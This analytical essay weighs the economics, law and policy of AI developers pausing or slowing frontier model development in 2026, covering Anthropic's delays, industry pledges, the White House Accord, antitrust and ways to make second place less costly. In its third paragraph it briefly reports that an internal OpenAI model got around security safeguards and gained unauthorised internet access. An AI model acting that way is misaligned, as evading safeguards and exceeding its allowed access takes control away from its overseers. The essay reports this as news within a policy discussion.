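Anthropic restricted its best model, Claude Mythos, for much of the spring of 2026. On April 7, it revealed that the unreleased model had learned on its own to find and exploit security flaws that had gone unnoticed for nearly two decades, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026). Anthropic's revenue still grew by 144% in the second quarter, when only selected customers could use Mythos, and by 47% in the third, when anyone could buy the closely related Fable 5.

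Restricting Mythos probably didn't cause the faster growth. Anthropic had other good models to sell, and the news that it had a model too dangerous to release was excellent advertising. It may also have had too few chips to serve Mythos to everyone, in which case it gave up little by restricting access.

Google briefly took first place on Artificial Analysis's index with Gemini 4 Carbon, even though only selected users could access the model. But a developer can rank high without earning comparable revenue, because the index includes models that most customers can't buy. Alphabet hasn't yet reported results for the quarter in which Carbon came out.

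OpenAI delayed training its most powerful models in September after an internal model got around security safeguards and gained unauthorised internet access, as Lotz (2026) reports in *Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails*. Two months later, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra was one of the two best models available. Astra's standing doesn't show whether the delay set OpenAI back, because a delay in training affects models that would have come out later.

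For the same reason, Anthropic's postponed training run can't yet have cost it any sales. The only early evidence is its share price, which rose about 7% when the market opened, according to *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model* (Nolan, 2026). That added more than $100 billion to the company's value, over twenty times the $5 billion estimated above for a 90-day delay. Investors evidently didn't think a six-week delay would ruin Anthropic.

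The rise is weak evidence of anything more. The shares had been trading for less than two weeks and had dipped below the flotation price the week before. Nolan also reports weekend rumours, unconfirmed by Anthropic, that the company had made a breakthrough in using AI to defeat encryption. The essay that announced the delay also contained a plan for legislation, which investors may have liked or disliked regardless of the delay.

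A more general problem is that developers choose when to hold back. They are most likely to do so when they already have a strong model on sale or a comfortable lead, so the companies that wait are the ones that would have done well anyway. Nobody can observe what Anthropic would have earned in the second quarter if it had sold Mythos to everyone in April. Measuring the effect of a delay would require a case in which a developer waited for a reason unrelated to its competitive position, such as a court order.

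### What developers have promised

In July, more than 1,200 employees of leading AI companies asked the US government, in a signed statement called "Pacing the Frontier", to help build the tools to slow AI development if that ever became necessary (Nolan 2026, *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*). OpenAI endorsed the statement, saying the world may need to pace AI "at some point in the future" (reproduced in Mowshowitz, *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace*), but this did not commit the company to doing anything before then.

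Amodei went further in September, writing in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) that developers must slow the improvement of their models so that work on the risks can keep up. But Mowshowitz reads Anthropic's October prospectus as a statement to investors that the company won't slow down alone. Anthropic would let outside evaluators work inside the company, but the rest of the plan had to apply across the industry.

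The November essay *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) calls a full stop "both infeasible and undesirable". It proposes legislation that would require, among other things, a wait of perhaps 60 to 90 days before a significantly more capable model could help build the next one. Another rule would block the training or release of models whose safety and security hadn't kept pace with their capability. Anthropic has adopted a 14-day version of the wait on its own, as an experiment. It has also paused the general release of new frontier models until it has better filters against misuse, and is moving over a hundred more people from building models to safety and security.

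Anthropic has done somewhat more on its own than its prospectus suggested, but much less than it wants the law to require. BNN Bloomberg's *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (2026), a Reuters story, attributes the gap between 14 days and 60 to 90 days to pressure to keep pace with rivals.

The 14-day wait probably sets Anthropic back very little, since its researchers can still use the previous model. If the new model would have made research 10% faster, Anthropic loses 1.4 days of progress by waiting two weeks. It would lose nine days by waiting 90. The loss would be much larger if each model greatly sped up work on the next. For example, if a new model doubled the pace of research, Anthropic would lose 14 days of progress at the old pace by waiting 14 days.

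The wait is also too short to add much safety. Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, supposes that six more generations of Claude separate today's models from ones that Anthropic can no longer stop. Six waits of 14 days add up to 84 days, which Häggström considers hopelessly inadequate. Häggström acknowledges that even this total is generous, because it treats each wait as a complete standstill.

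Some written safety policies also depend on what rivals do. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework of April 2025 says the company may relax its requirements if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI promises to announce any such change and to check that it doesn't meaningfully raise the overall risk. Anthropic revised its Responsible Scaling Policy in February 2026, and now promises to delay development if it leads the race and considers the risk of catastrophe significant.

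There is a sensible argument for each clause. A careful developer may not make the world any safer by dropping out while a careless one carries on. But a promise to wait only when leading is worth little when three developers are nearly tied, because each can reasonably say that it isn't the leader.

### Would anyone follow?

A debate in autumn 2026 about stopping alone turned on how rivals would respond. The blogger Scott Alexander argued against a policy known as SURA, for "Stop Unilaterally, Raise Awareness". Alexander prefers that the more careful companies build up a lead and then spend it on making their models safe. Decker (2026), in *Three Points About AI Safety*, makes the same case in economic terms. Safety measures cost money and time, so a developer can afford them only if it is ahead and has some market power, and trailing companies would catch up during a pause. (A company that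 works on automating labour, Mechanize, sponsored the post.)

Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency network Ethereum, objects that this amounts to the same plan as openly racing for dominance. In *Contra Scott on SURA* (2026), he writes that both plans rest on the belief that "we are the good guys" and so should get there first. If several companies believe this about themselves, they all speed up. Amodei concedes part of the point, writing that Anthropic can do more to pull others towards safer practices when it leads, but that "being ahead also accelerates the field".

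In *Against strawmanning unilateral pauses*, Irving (2026) defends a more limited pause. One developer would stop research on more capable models, define the pause to suit its own teams, and move the staff to safety and existing products. If rivals didn't follow, it would start training again.

Making a pause conditional on rivals pausing too limits how much the developer can lose. If it waited 30 days for rivals to respond, a developer with 27% of the market would lose about 16% of its share, and could then start winning it back. It is harder to decide whether a rival has paused, because it might announce a pause and train in secret, or cut back only a little and call that a pause. Irving accepts that companies rarely act on such ambiguous evidence, and concludes that they may be no more willing to agree to a conditional pause than to an unconditional one.

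### The White House Accord

On September 29, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX promised more outside checking by signing the White House Accord on Super Intelligence with President Trump. The accord is voluntary and covers internal controls, audits and board oversight, according to Mascellino's *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (2026). Free Press Journal's *US President Donald Trump, Tech Giants Sign 'Morally Binding' Frontier AI Safety* (2026) adds that the auditors are to be independent and that federal legislation could follow.

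The Accord contains no limit on speed. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, sums up its terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves." Because all the signatories take on similar burdens, a company doesn't lose its place by complying. But a developer that finishes first gains as much as before, so developers still have the same reason to hurry.

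Auditors who can see what a company is training could make a later slowdown easier, if their job includes telling others what they find. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, mutual restraint breaks down when rivals can race in secret for too long, and such auditors could shorten that period. An audit that reports only to the company's own board wouldn't help.

### Would a joint slowdown be legal?

An agreement among developers to wait together might break competition law, even if each would lose much less than by waiting alone. The main US statute, the Sherman Act, bans agreements that unreasonably restrain trade. Competitors who agree to produce less usually do so to raise prices, and an agreement to release fewer new models could have the same effect. Each developer would save on training and could sell its old models for longer without fear that a rival would make them obsolete, so a pause for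 safety could look much like a cartel from the outside.

Good intentions may not be a defence in an antitrust case. In 1978, the US Supreme Court struck down an engineering society's ban on competitive bidding by its members. The society had argued that low bids led to unsafe work, but the Court said that an argument against competition itself belonged in Congress.

In *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks*, Felstead (2025) argues that fear of such cases can deter even lawful cooperation. Felstead thinks the law should clearly protect developers that test each other's models, report accidents to one another or share safety methods. Felstead also lists an agreement to pause if a model crosses a set danger threshold. Such an agreement should be easier to defend than a general slowdown, because it restricts output only when there is a specific danger. Anthropic asked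 regulators for guidance on these issues in 2024, the year the US competition agencies withdrew their general guidelines on cooperation between competitors.

Congress could solve the problem by limiting the pace of development by law, since companies that obey a law aren't colluding. It could also exempt certain safety agreements from antitrust law. If Congress does neither, a developer can still lawfully slow down on its own and hope that others copy it. Irving's conditional pause comes close to this, though a regulator might see a public offer to wait if rivals wait as an invitation to collude.

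### Do speed limits protect incumbents?

David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, called Amodei's November plan "regulatory capture", Axios reported in December. The charge is that established companies ask for rules that they can afford to follow and newcomers can't. Anthropic does have an interest, since it is among the companies whose position a slowdown would preserve.

The charge fits some rules better than others. Audits and risk assessments are fixed costs. If they came to $500 million a year, they would add 2.5% to the costs of a developer that spends $20 billion and 50% to the costs of one that spends $1 billion. Amodei's plan avoids much of this problem by applying only to companies at or near the frontier, but a newcomer would still face the full cost just as it became a serious competitor.

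A waiting period would instead shorten leads and help challengers catch up. It applies to a developer whose new model is significantly more capable than existing ones, and followers can keep working while that developer waits. The tighter export controls that Amodei also wants would do more to protect American incumbents, by holding back Chinese open-weight models.

Other parts of the plan would expose Anthropic to more risk. According to Mowshowitz's *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (2026), Amodei wants states to remain free to pass stricter laws in most areas and opposes shielding a company from lawsuits because it complied with the regulations. A company that only wanted protection would more likely ask for one weak national law and immunity from lawsuits.

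### Making second place less costly

Developers would also have less reason to race if falling behind hurt them less, and sharing computing power might help with that. Felstead proposes pooling chips for safety work, which would make that work cheaper but wouldn't do much for a company that had lost its customers. A guarantee that it could rent chips from the leader at a fair price would help such a company more. The leader would be unlikely to offer this voluntarily while chips are scarce, unless it owned part of the company that had fallen behind.

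Such shareholdings already exist; Google owns part of Anthropic. Suppose two rivals each own a fraction a of the other. The winner then shares some of its gains with the loser, so the prize gap shrinks to (1 − 2a) times its former size. With 10% stakes, a gap of $90 billion falls to $72 billion, and in the simple contest model each rival would spend $18 billion on the race instead of $22.5 billion. Sharing gains also weakens the incentive to cut prices, which is why competition authorities distrust cross-ownership.

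Rules that let customers move their data and applications freely would help a developer win back customers when its late model came out, but they would also let more customers leave during the delay. Compared with lock-in, easy switching makes a short pause riskier but a long one easier to recover from.

Pledges to share the winnings reduce the prize directly. In 2020, Cullen O'Keefe and colleagues proposed a "windfall clause", under which AI companies would promise to give away part of any extraordinarily large profits. If three developers were racing for $90 billion and had all promised to give away half, each would spend $10 billion instead of $20 billion in the contest model. The promise has to be binding, and developers have to make it before anyone knows who will win, because a clear leader would have little reason to sign.

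OpenAI's 2018 charter makes a more radical pledge to "stop competing with and start assisting" any safety-conscious project with compatible values that comes close to building AGI first. That would end the race between the two developers, but OpenAI would have to decide that its rival met these conditions, at a time when OpenAI had the most to lose by saying so.
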